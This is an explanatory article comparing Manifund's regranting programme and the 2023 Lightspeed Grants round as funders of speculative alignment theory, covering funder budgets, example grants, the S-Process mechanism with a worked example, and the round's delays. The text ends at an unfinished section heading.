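# Manifund Regranting and the 2023 Lightspeed Grants Round as Funders of Speculative Alignment Theory

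## Who funded alignment theory in 2023, and what counts as theory

In mid-2023, donors began funding AI safety projects through Manifund's regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Both programmes promised applicants faster answers than existing funders gave. Manifund gave budgets to individual experts, who each decided alone what to fund, while Lightspeed ran a single round in which about five people shared the judging. Much of the money went to experiments on AI models, policy work and outreach. Some went to alignment theory, where it is unusually hard to tell which projects are worth funding.

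### Alignment theory

Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work on how to make an AI system's goals and behaviour safe. Its main output is a definition, a theorem or sometimes just a careful argument, rather than experiments on models.

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that asks what goals, agents, beliefs and choices are in mathematical terms. One such problem is defining what it means for a system to have a goal. Decision theory usually starts from a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent with goal U picks the action a that has the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. This defines how to act given U, but safety researchers often need to start from a system and work out what goal, if any, it has. The definition is nearly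 empty for that purpose, because for any behaviour one can write down a U that equals 1 if the system does exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. By this standard, even a falling rock perfectly maximises a utility function. One possible repair is to accept U as the system's goal only when U takes far fewer symbols to write down than the behaviour it explains. But then somebody has to choose the language in which to count symbols, and show that the result does not depend on that choice.

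A quite different kind of theory concerns how neural networks learn. Training a network means adjusting its parameters, and different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. If a toy network multiplies its input by a and then by b, setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same output as setting a = 1 and b = 6. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models with this kind of redundancy, relates the amount of redundancy around a solution to how strongly learning favours it. Safety researchers hope such a theory could help them notice when new structure forms inside a network during training.

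Funders can't track progress with a score in either case. A competent reader can check a proof, but a correct theorem about the wrong definition does nothing for safety, and it may take years before anyone tries the definition on a real system and discovers the problem. Competent readers are also scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the funders described below, agreed in this period to pay $100,000 towards a two-year stipend for Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant and went on to run Lightspeed Grants, had engaged relatively little with the core of Kosoy's work and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He relied on references and on the quality of her contributions to other discussions. Manifund's staff had similar trouble assessing their own experts. In a review of its first year, Manifund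 wrote that it was "really hard for us to make judgements about their decisions", since those decisions rested on knowledge the staff lacked.

### The established funders

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2023 came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was by far the largest. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that annual giving across all causes had nearly doubled in two years to more than $750 million, and that the staff had more than doubled to about 110. Its main funder was Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*).

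The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came second. McAleese (2023), in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, put its spending on AI safety at about $7 million in 2022 and about $13 million in the first round of 2023 alone. Most of this money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose fortune McAleese put at about $900 million. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then decide what to pay. Its assessors enter their funding preferences into the S-Process, which combines them by simulation.

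The LTFF worked on a smaller scale. It took applications and made many small grants to individuals, so it was a natural place for a lone theorist to apply. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh et al., 2024) reports that the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over those eleven months, or about $38,000 each. The fund accepted 19% of all applications, or 24% excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation.

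These funders drew on some of the same money. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. In the second half of 2023, SFF and Lightspeed together recommended about $760,000 of Tallinn's money for the LTFF. So when one fund rejected an applicant and another accepted them, different evaluators might have been allocating the same donor's money.

The best figures for comparing the funders' sizes are from 2024. A comment under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that year's AI safety funding at $111.2 million, of which Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, SFF $13.2 million, the LTFF $4 million and Manifund $1.5 million. The gap between the largest funder and the others has since widened. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 2025 donations of $400 million for Coefficient Giving, $35 million for SFF, $6 million for Manifund and $3 million for the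 LTFF. All these figures cover AI safety as a whole, of which theory is only one part.

### The gap that FTX left

The FTX Future Fund was another large funder for most of 2022. It launched that February with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

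The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting, in which a donor gives parts of a grant budget to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide alone what to fund. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) described a first cohort of 21 people, with budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. The fund explained, "Large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." Staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and otherwise left regrantors to find and judge projects themselves. The fund paid its regrantors and kept their names private, whereas Manifund later did not pay its regrantors and made their names public. By mid-June 2022 the programme had grown to more than 100 regrantors, who had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Sixty of these, worth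 about $11 million, were for artificial intelligence.

It is less clear how much the regrantors gave away. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reported that by 1 September they had promised over $50 million, on top of $160 million committed by the fund's staff. When Manifund announced its own programme a year later, it put the regrantors' total at about $100 million over six months. That figure is close to the Future Fund's budget for the trial, so Manifund may have mistaken the budget for the amount spent.

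FTX collapsed in November 2022. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the Future Fund's whole team had resigned in an open letter, which warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Some of the demand seems to have moved to the remaining funds. The LTFF received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, while having less to give. At the end of 2022 it raised its standard to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, and by the summer of 2023 it was holding back about 40% of the grants that met the new standard. Applicants also waited longer for answers. Manifund's founders had experienced the long waits after the collapse themselves, and Manifund cited those waits as one reason for starting a regranting programme.

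### Who paid for Manifund and Lightspeed

Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a company that runs a prediction market with play money. In 2023 Rachel Weinberg was its only full-time employee, and Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, worked on it about half-time. That May the two met an anonymous donor, whom they call "D", who had liked the Future Fund's regranting and wanted to sponsor regrantors of their own. Manifund announced the programme with 14 regrantors, funded by "an anonymous donor's contribution of $1.5 million" and smaller grants from funders in effective altruism.

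According to Manifund's review of the year, D chose five well-known people, who could each direct up to about $400,000 from a pool of $1.4 million. Chen and Weinberg thought five were too few for a lively discussion, so they added others, eleven in all, with about $50,000 each. Manifund funded this second pool of about $400,000 from its own budget, mostly with a general-support grant from SFF.

This is where Tallinn comes in, at one remove. The grant lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund give him as the source of $1,241,000 to Manifund's parent charity in the first half of 2023, for the general support of Manifold Markets, and this is very probably the grant that Manifund drew on. His money may therefore have covered something like a fifth of the regranting budget. Manifund's staff, though, made the decision to spend it on regrantors and chose who they would be. It would be easy to read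 2023 as the year in which one rich donor tried out two methods side by side, and that reading is wrong. Manifund in fact asked Lightspeed for regranting money and did not get it. (It asked Open Philanthropy too, with the same result.)

Lightspeed Grants was tied much more directly to Tallinn, its main funder. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, organised the round and opened it in June 2023 with a budget of $5 million. The final recommendations came to $9.62 million. They are listed in a column under Tallinn's name in the results that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published for its own round of late 2023.

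The Lightspeed and SFF rounds ran at the same time, with similar applicants and the same largest donor, but they had different evaluators (the people whose preferences enter the S-Process). Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF then took them into account to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. The $9.62 million was not all new money, because some recipients had already received a speculation grant, a quick grant that one person makes before a round ends and the evaluators judge afterwards. In those cases, the earlier payment could cover part of what Lightspeed recommended.

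### Which grants count as theory

Neither channel kept a separate account for theory, so any estimate of how much they spent on it needs a rule. A grant counts if it falls into one of these groups:

- (a) Theory proper, such as agent foundations. An entry in the Lightspeed list called "Jha Agent Foundations Research", for $100,400, is a plain case.
- (b) Mixed work, in which researchers develop a mathematical theory and test it on networks. "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" ($50,900) goes here, since developmental interpretability uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms in a network during training.
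- (c) Groups and events that support theorists, such as the "Agency Foundations Hackathon" ($9,000).

Experiments on models that test no such theory stay out, however conceptual their motivation, and so do policy and outreach.

The rule is hard to apply to Lightspeed. Of the 95 Lightspeed grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, 68 have only a short label, with the purpose left "TBD" until an announcement from Lightspeed, and Lightcone treated publishing its own list as a low priority once SFF's table was out. Those 68 grants total about $4.7 million, almost half of the round. "Payor Alignment Research" received $266,000, and the label could describe either mathematical or experimental work. SFF's 2026 list includes research on the foundations of formal verification led by James Payor, which suggests mathematics, though Payor may have changed subject in the intervening three years.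 "Wang AI Safety Research" ($244,500) is even vaguer. Whether these two grants are counted as theory changes theory's share of the round by about five percentage points. Most of the other 27 entries name an organisation and record "general support", which may pay for both theory and experiments. Any figure for the share of Lightspeed's money that went to theory is therefore a fairly rough estimate.

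Manifund's grants are easier to sort because each has a public page with a project description, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. But the platform's categories are too broad to separate theory from experiments. Manifund counted 27 projects and $1.57 million under technical AI safety in 2023, and $400,000 of that came from one regrantor for experiments on language models, mostly to pay for computing.

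## The case for giving individual experts their own grant budgets

Manifund's founders thought AI safety lacked grantmakers' attention as well as money. In Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023), which Open Philanthropy turned down, they wrote that "central grantmaker time has been a bottleneck on nurturing impactful projects". The few professionals at a large funder can read only so many applications and know only so many people. Manifund wanted to find people who already knew part of the field through their day jobs and let each of them fund work there without convincing a committee.

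### One grant from start to finish

One example is a $7,200 grant to Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The grant did not fund alignment theory, but Manifund lists it among its best regrants.

Usually a donor gives money to Manifund's parent charity, divides it among chosen regrantors, and can later raise the budgets of those who do well. Long's money came from Joel Becker, who had previously run a fellowship programme and held one of the $50,000 budgets that Manifund itself funded.

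Most regrants begin with a conversation, though applicants can also post a proposal on Manifund's site, much as on Kickstarter, and hope that a regrantor or a member of the public funds it. Becker and Long had shared a house for a couple of months in early 2023. Long told Becker about experiments on AI consciousness that required access to a leading lab's models. He had decided not to ask for that access yet, partly because the request might annoy people. Becker found this "preposterous" and encouraged him to be bolder. This led Long to request five weeks' salary in a proposal titled *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, so that he could write a research strategy and spend more time on experiments.

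Becker then had to explain the grant in a public comment. He estimated that press work and job hunting took Long about 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over five weeks, which he rounded up to 120 and priced at $60 an hour. He also acknowledged that Long did not strictly need the money, that the grant could redirect only part of Long's time, and that he himself was "extremely out-of-my-depth" in the subject and had to rely on Long's good sense. He disclosed that the two had been housemates.

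Manifund's staff screen a grant only after the regrantor has chosen it. They check that it is legitimate, legal, and consistent with the charity's mission. Manifund refuses donations to political campaigns, looks further into for-profit companies, and gives extra scrutiny to regrantors who fund their own projects. It can veto any grant, but promises to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". The rules do not require staff to judge whether the research is good or whether somebody else would have paid for it.

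After approval, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Other users added $4,820 to Becker's $7,200, and Long withdrew $10,000, apparently some months later.

Long has called the grant "absolutely clutch". He used the time to finish a paper with Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, on whether a model's reports about itself could be evidence of its moral status. About a year after the grant, he founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Eleos still had three people when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him in November 2025.

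Long and Perez were already working on their paper when Becker paid the $7,200, and Becker thought he could free up a bit less than half of Long's time. Nobody can tell whether Eleos AI would exist without those five weeks. But by Becker's account, Long would not have asked for the money unprompted, so a fund that waits for applications would probably have missed him.

### What regrantors know about people

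Manifund's main argument is that experts know things about other people that donors cannot look up. Richardson's review for Manifund, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, gives the example of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Donors can easily learn that Hubinger does good work, but it is much harder for them to learn which younger researchers he would back. He had mentored the leader of the group that became Timaeus before he funded it.

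Becker checked this argument against his own grants in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He had expected his large professional network to be his advantage, but concluded that he had been "pretty wrong". Of his eight grants, only Long's came from private knowledge he would have had anyway, and only one other came from asking his contacts for recommendations. He guessed that he had talked to too few people in person that year. He also thought that part of a $50,000 budget was too little for the most ambitious ideas, such as starting an organisation, and that his contacts were not in the habit of looking for projects.

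A wide circle of acquaintances may therefore be less useful to regrantors than Manifund hoped. Supervising someone's research for months gives a different kind of knowledge, which could be more valuable in alignment theory than in most fields because so few people can read the work. A regrantor from Vanessa Kosoy's subfield might not have needed the simple explanation that Habryka could not find.

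But a mentor probably shares the student's views about which definitions are promising, and so may be among the last to notice if the whole approach is mistaken. A commenter under Manifund's launch post made the related point that regrantors with similar backgrounds would find similar people. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, conceded that the first group was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric". A regrantor who lived in Latin America replied that this had "basically no effect on what I choose to fund", and that a varied knowledge of opportunities mattered more. He seems right about theory, since a theorist in Brazil needs a regrantor who understands the theory more than one who lives nearby.

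### Speed, and going out to look

A regrantor can decide on a grant without waiting for a committee to meet. At its launch, Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025, money could reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. One grantee, commenting on Becker's reflections, recalled that other funders had paid nine months later than they said they would.

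Manifund took less time to pay grants than its regrantors took to choose them. A week after the launch, Manifund was "less happy" with the number and size of the grants. The five regrantors with the largest budgets were busy people, and Manifund concluded that $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. Until the last weeks of December, much of their money looked likely to go unspent. Then three of them recommended so many grants that the budget ran out, and Manifund had to refuse two that it would otherwise have approved. It admitted that these projects, or slightly better ones, could have had the money earlier in the year.

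The value of a fast funding decision depends on what the project needs. A team running experiments may be stuck until it can pay for computing. Perez's team was in this position when the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it $200,000, followed by another $200,000 two months later. Theorists mostly need a salary, so a quick grant helps those who would otherwise take another job much more than those who would have worked on the same problem while waiting.

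Richardson argues that "in a world of exponential curves, mere months matter". A few months are a small part of a theoretical project that may take years to prove useful, but they matter more if dangerous AI systems could arrive before the project is finished.

Regrantors can also seek out projects, whereas Manifund describes Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF as relying on applications. For example, Becker and another regrantor, Renan Araujo, invited nine people with ties to China to apply for small research scholarships. But the contrast with larger funders is not that sharp. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which Manifund hosts, describes Coefficient Giving's grants as usually coming from its own research. Manifund credits its regrantors with initiating 16 grants in 2023 and supporting 56, so they spent much of their effort on projects that someone else had brought forward.

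Searching also takes time. Becker, posting as joel bkr, estimated that his regranting would have taken about 59 hours if he had not enjoyed it and let it take longer. That is roughly seven hours per grant made, including time spent on proposals he rejected. Seven hours is plenty of time to check someone's references, but reading a single difficult mathematical paper could easily take that long. A regrantor who already works on the subject has done much of that reading, whereas an outsider would have to rely on other people's opinions.

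### The first $100,000 and the last

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund argues that donors should trust part-time grantmakers because "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". A funder that ranks its options pays for the best ones first, so its last $100,000 goes to the weakest projects it still accepts. A researcher who comes across three good projects in a year can fund those three and stop. Manifund's claim can therefore be true even if the professional is the better judge.

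The argument fails if the professional would have paid for the same three projects anyway. It also assumes that the professional is running out of good options, which was doubtful in 2023. The LTFF then lacked money for many grants that met its own standard, so another $100,000 would have paid for projects its staff already considered good. The argument is stronger in 2026, when the *Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving alone to donate about $1 billion.

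Becker, who likes the programme, worried about how it would grow. Each regrantor hears of only a few opportunities, so the early grants look unusually strong and later ones should be worse. This is a reason to give small budgets to many people rather than add to a successful regrantor's budget, and Manifund has wanted to do both. In alignment theory, few people can judge the work, so there may not be many people to give budgets to.

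### What public reasons can show

Manifund's founders hoped that publishing each grant and the reasons for it would help recipients raise more money and let donors examine each regrantor's record.

Some evidence supports the first of these. Regrantors gave $9,000 towards Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, a survey of research in the field. Matt Putz, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, learned of the proposal through one of Manifund's posts, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Manifund also believes its regrantors' comments helped Timaeus raise money from SFF.

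The records have done less to attract donors. Manifund had hoped that good grants would lead people to donate to regrantors' budgets, but hardly anyone did in 2023, and Becker saw only one person do so. Manifund did raise Hubinger's budget that year, but because he was making so many grants, well before anyone could know how they would turn out.

Theory grants take the longest to produce a useful track record. In its 2026 appeal, Manifund lists six successes from 2023 and 2024 and judges them largely by how much the grantees grew, how much they raised and who used their work. Timaeus is the only one of the six that does theory, and theory is only part of its work. Later funding mainly shows that other funders liked a project, and their approval is not independent evidence if they had read the regrantor's public endorsement. It is still a tempting measure because it arrives within a year or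 two, while a definition may take much longer to prove useful.

### Good fits and poor fits

By 2025 Manifund had decided that regrants should be local, small and fast. "Local" means that the regrantor found the project through their own network before a large funder knew of it. "Small" refers to the recipient, since an organisation that has raised over $1 million can probably approach large funders itself. Manifund was therefore less excited about Hubinger's grant to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, than about his grants to people he had mentored there. It asks regrantors to spend at least five hours a month on regranting, and mostly avoids choosing people who can already direct a philanthropist's money.

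Richardson applied similar standards to six past grants. His favourites were Timaeus, Leech's review and ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. ChinaTalk received $37,000 when it ran part-time on a budget of $35,000 a year, and it later covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media did.

The poor fits were much larger:

- Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that already had major funders, for a test of AI capabilities whose details were confidential.
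- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs.
- Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation that Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

These three grants totalled $550,000, compared with about $189,000 for the three favourites. Chen noticed that the poor fits tended to be large grants to established organisations, each made by one very busy regrantor. He added that the grants might still be good, but that a donor didn't need a regranting programme to make them. Hendrycks disputed his place on the list. Gleave defended the SaferAI grant, partly because SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

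Richardson's worry about Epoch AI went further, because he thought tests of this kind might do harm by helping companies make AI more capable. Under regranting, Aschenbrenner could send the money without a second expert's agreement. Similar concerns persisted that November, when Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, asked LessWrong readers which of the Future Fund's grants had done the most harm. He sensed that "freewheeling regranting much like 2022" might be returning.

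Sole responsibility can also delay funding for good projects. Chen remembered a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. Everyone thought both were obviously good, but each regrantor hoped another would pay. To break such a deadlock, Becker sometimes made a small early grant to show interest and give others something to build on.

### Objections at the launch

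When Manifund announced the programme, several commenters raised doubts. One, whom Chen addressed as Ozzie, was more enthusiastic about funding sizeable organisations than tiny ones. Chen replied that he had done better each time he moved to a smaller company, and that regrantors could also fund single projects inside large organisations. Ozzie answered that start-ups are worth backing because a few of them become very large, which a tiny charity might never do. This objection is weaker for theory, where one person with a salary can produce the whole result, but it applies to anyone hoping to build a research group around that person.

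Ozzie also thought that only donors should see some details, such as a grantee's medical expenses. Chen wanted almost nothing to be private, apart from dangerous knowledge such as how to build a bomb, though he gave a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year. Another commenter pointed out that people with rare names are easier to find in a search engine than somebody called John Smith, and may decide not to apply if they have to ask for money in public. Rejections are public too. The open call drew 150 proposals in 2023 and Manifund funded 54 grants that year, so most applicants had asked in public and received nothing. Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to go to other funders, and it has kept its own grants public.

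The sharpest exchange was about who had received budgets. Chen and his co-founder Rachel Weinberg, who are married, each had $50,000, and an anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg had no grantmaking experience. Chen explained that they needed to use their own site as regrantors to improve it. Others suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for that. Weinberg agreed that the arrangement looked bad, but argued that the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Her answer was fair at the time, but by the end of the year Manifund had a waiting list of promising regrantors who could have used the money.

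### Budgets, and the plans for 2026

Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects in 2023, most of it for technical AI safety. Regrantors gave about $1.9 million of this, and members of the public supplied some of the rest. Thirty-four of the projects sold impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if it later wins a prize. By mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant.

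| Programme | Regrantors | Starting budget for each | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chosen by the donor | 5 | up to about $400,000 | $1.4 million |
| 2023, chosen by Manifund | 11 | about $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 2025 | 13 | $100,000 or more | $2.1 million |
| 2026, smaller plan | 10–15 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| 2026, larger plan | 35 | $200,000 for 15 people, $50,000 for 20 | $5 million |

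The 2025 regrantors spent nearly all of their budget on 146 grants between spring 2025 and June 2026. Manifund then asked donors for at least $2 million for a new programme, and later listed 34 people to whom it hoped to give $50,000 each if it raised that sum. Many had agreed, but Manifund did not yet know whether many others were interested. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, is the clearest example of a theorist on the list. Most of the others work on experiments or policy, or are investors and founders, so the plan would do little for theory unless they sought out areas they know less well.

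The other new idea was for regrantors to use their own money. Manifund had noticed that many of its best regrantors worked at AI companies and were becoming rich enough to give. It invited people who had at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 to choose their own grants, while it handled the agreements and payments and provided the charitable status that individual researchers lack. Manifund's *Find funding fast* reports that the AI researcher Leo Gao had already tried this arrangement, making ten grants of $10,000 by the middle of the year.

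Little else had visibly come of the plans by 1 November 2026. The *Bulletin* of that date records $7.05 million in donations through Manifund so far that year, but this covers the whole platform. A separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, made $2.77 million in grants there. The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch was running a $500,000 fund on the site with an open call for proposals, and the *Bulletin* lists no new group of regrantors for 2026. Becker, one of the programme's most enthusiastic members, still had $99,164 in his account and had last made grants about seven months earlier.

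## The case for a fast shared grant round

A Manifund regrantor could act quickly because nobody else had to agree. Lightspeed Grants tried to be similarly fast while having several people compare the same applications and split the cost of the ones they liked. Oliver Habryka, who ran the round, had made grants with the LTFF and SFF for more than five years and thought both applicants and donors could be served better.

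### Slow answers and donor chicken

Habryka complained that applications were needlessly complicated and that funders took months to answer, often with no communication in the meantime. Such delays slow down small experiments, because someone who wants to try an idea for two months and expand it if it works may have to wait for a funder both before and after the trial.

He also blamed "donor chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. The website of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026, explains the incentive by comparing donors with investors. Investors want to go first because investing early gets them more of a company for their money, but donors get no shares and do best by going last. If others pay for a project, a donor who waited can spend the money on something that nobody else would support. Manifund's regrantors had also waited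 for one another to fund Timaeus.

Donor chicken mostly delays popular projects. An unusual theory project may have only one willing donor, or none, so no donor is waiting for another to fund it. A shared round can still help such a project indirectly, because a donor who likes it spends less on popular projects and has more left for it.

Habryka designed Lightspeed's application to take one or two hours. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $5 million, edit their applications after submitting them, and fill in the form during weekly online sessions if they tended to procrastinate. Those without their own charity, such as theorists working alone, could get charitable status through an outside organisation. When one reader objected that working out the tax on a grant could alone take more than two hours, Habryka agreed but told people to apply anyway.

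He also wanted to make giving easier. A rich person with no foundation could fund friends' projects, or give the money to something like the LTFF and see little of where it went. Lightspeed would instead let donors read the applications and choose which evaluators to trust, or bring their own. Habryka later said the whole point was to attract funders besides Jaan Tallinn. By that standard the 2023 round achieved little, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists all of the round's recommendations under Tallinn's name.

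### How the procedure divides the money

Lightspeed adapted SFF's S-Process. Lightcone and the funders chose about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for how many applicants and referees they knew.

For each project, an evaluator draws a curve that shows how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. The curve usually slopes downwards. For example, the first $40,000 might let a researcher leave another job, while the next $10,000 might only pay for travel. An evaluator's money goes to whichever project has the most valuable next dollar, so the curves rank the projects and show when to stop funding one and move to another.

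Each funder then decides how much money each evaluator should distribute, and a program does the following:

1. It spends each evaluator's budget as if that evaluator were the only one.
2. Where several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a project, it keeps one dollar and refunds the rest equally. If n evaluators overlap, each gets back (n − 1)/n of what they paid. Four evaluators who each gave a project $1,000 would get back $750 each.
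3. It spends each refund on whatever that evaluator would fund next.
4. It repeats these steps until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

Suppose evaluators A and B have $100,000 each. A would first give up to $60,000 to a theory project, T, then up to $40,000 to an interpretability project, I, and anything left to a third project, X. B has no interest in T and would give up to $40,000 to I and the rest to a governance project, G.

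| Project | A pays at first | B pays at first | After the refunds | Final grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | $60,000 | – | no change | $60,000 |
| I | $40,000 | $40,000 | each gets $20,000 back | $40,000 |
| X | – | – | A adds $20,000 | $20,000 |
| G | – | $60,000 | B adds $20,000 | $80,000 |

The program stops there because A and B spend their refunds on different projects. If A had put the $20,000 into G instead, the two would have overlapped again and been refunded $10,000 each, then $5,000 each, and so on.

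Proposal T gets the full amount A wanted for it, although B would have given it nothing. If A and B had needed to agree on every grant, only proposal I would have received money.

The refunds can also help T directly. Suppose A has only $80,000 and likes I slightly more than T. At first, $40,000 of A's money goes to each. B also pays for I, so A gets $20,000 back and can spend it on T, which again ends up with $60,000. Without the refund, T would have been $20,000 short.

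### One keen evaluator, or none

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) states that the S-Process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. In SFF's version, the evaluators vote on what to discuss, discuss their views, and revise their curves before the process ends. An evaluator who dislikes a grant can publicly disown it, though nobody did so in the late 2023 round.

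The S-Process suits theory fairly well. Most evaluators will not be able to follow a given piece of agent foundations work, and they may reasonably give it a low value. If the scores were averaged, theirs would outweigh the opinion of the one person who understood it, but under the S-Process they only opt out of sharing the cost.

But if no evaluator is keen on a project, it gets nothing, however good it is. Five people chosen for general reasoning may easily include no one who can understand a particular theory. Manifund had 16 regrantors in 2023, so it had more chances to include the right person, although each could spend less. The keen evaluator also needs a large enough budget. If the funders had given A only $30,000, T would have received half of what A wanted for it.

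The procedure does not fully eliminate donor chicken either. A could pretend not to care about I and leave B to pay for it. A's money would then go to T ($60,000) and X ($40,000), and B's to I ($40,000) and G ($60,000). X would get $20,000 more than if A had been honest, and G would get $20,000 less. If B also pretended not to care about I, nobody would pay for it.

In a 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka gave this as one reason for letting the funder decide last. A funder can read the evaluators' reasoning, see which grants an extra million dollars would produce, and then decide how much to give and through whom. Funders who think someone is gaming the system, or just reasoning badly, can cut that person's budget or withdraw. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for SFF four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) that people can game the process to some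 extent, but not without making it obvious.

A donor who decides last can try the process without first trusting anyone with a large sum. A regranting donor takes more risk, since the regrantor can spend the budget before the donor has seen any projects. But funders are less able to check evaluators' judgments about theory than about most other work. Habryka suggests that a new funder spend about ten hours reading the evaluators' notes and debates. That may be enough to notice careless arguments, but a funder with no mathematical training still won't be able to tell whether an evaluator is right about a theory.

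### The 2023 round

Lightspeed took applications until 6 July 2023 and received about 600 requests. The default amounts requested totaled about $150 million, and the maximum amounts totaled $350 million. Habryka found $15–20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and guessed that with more time he would have found another $5–10 million.

The round's final recommendations totaled $9.62 million, nearly twice the original budget of $5 million and about 6% of the default requests. This was between half and two-thirds of the amount Habryka had already judged worth funding. Other evaluators might have drawn the line elsewhere, but his estimate suggests that there were more good projects than the round could fund.

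The money came in two tranches. The amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists add up to about $5.7 million for the first and $3.9 million for the second. Of the 95 recipients, 27 received nothing in the first tranche, including Timaeus. Habryka has explained that Lightspeed reversed some rejections because extra money arrived late. By then, a rejected theorist may already have accepted another job.

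Lightspeed promised all applicants an answer within 60 days, around the start of August, and those who opted for a "venture grant" an answer within 14 days. Venture grants were speculation grants under a different name, made by people in SFF's existing programme. The evaluators would later raise or lower these people's budgets depending on how valuable their grants seemed.

More than 200 applicants chose to be considered for both a venture grant and the main round. On 29 July Lightspeed told them that the venture grant period had ended, that they would probably hear about the main round on 14 August, and that money would go out by the end of that month. One applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, had still heard nothing months later. Habryka found that an email sent to the applicant on 8 August had bounced.

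JJ Hepburn, who had recently shut down his organisation AI Safety Support after a bad experience as an LTFF applicant, later gave a mixed verdict. He thought it was a mistake to name the fund after speed, which other funders had failed at, because the name raised expectations. He also thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a round meant to be fast. As far as he knew, nobody had ever run it quickly, and one missing input could hold up the whole calculation. He remembered the decisions taking much longer than expected.

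Hepburn still considered the round very good overall and wanted someone to run it again. As an applicant, he minded uncertainty most. He argued that expecting an answer in 30 days and getting it in 35 is worse than expecting it in 90 and getting it in 85. Lightspeed had announced a clear date and kept people informed, which he thought the LTFF had not done.

Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood both Lightspeed and the S-Process. Both included speculation grants, the fastest way of making grants that he knew of. He recalled that everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get one, and that the main decisions came at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

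The dates in the emails fit Habryka's memory of the main round better than Hepburn's, but it is less clear from them whether the 14-day promise was kept. The message closing the venture grants went out more than three weeks after the application deadline, so some applicants may have waited longer than two weeks for a definite no.

Hepburn was right about the S-Process, though, which took about two months. The fast part of Lightspeed worked much like regranting, with one person deciding alone. The shared round added a later check on those decisions, which Manifund lacked. A venture grantor who backed weak projects would have less to spend next time, and the people judging those projects would have compared them with hundreds of others.

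Fixed rounds have another drawback for theory. Hepburn preferred them because everyone applies and hears back at the same time, and because applicants compete only with one another. A defender of the LTFF's rolling applications replied that some proposals take far longer to assess than others. A round delays decisions on easy cases and forces evaluators to reject proposals that might be good but are too hard to judge by the deadline, as many theory proposals are.

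### Why there was no second round

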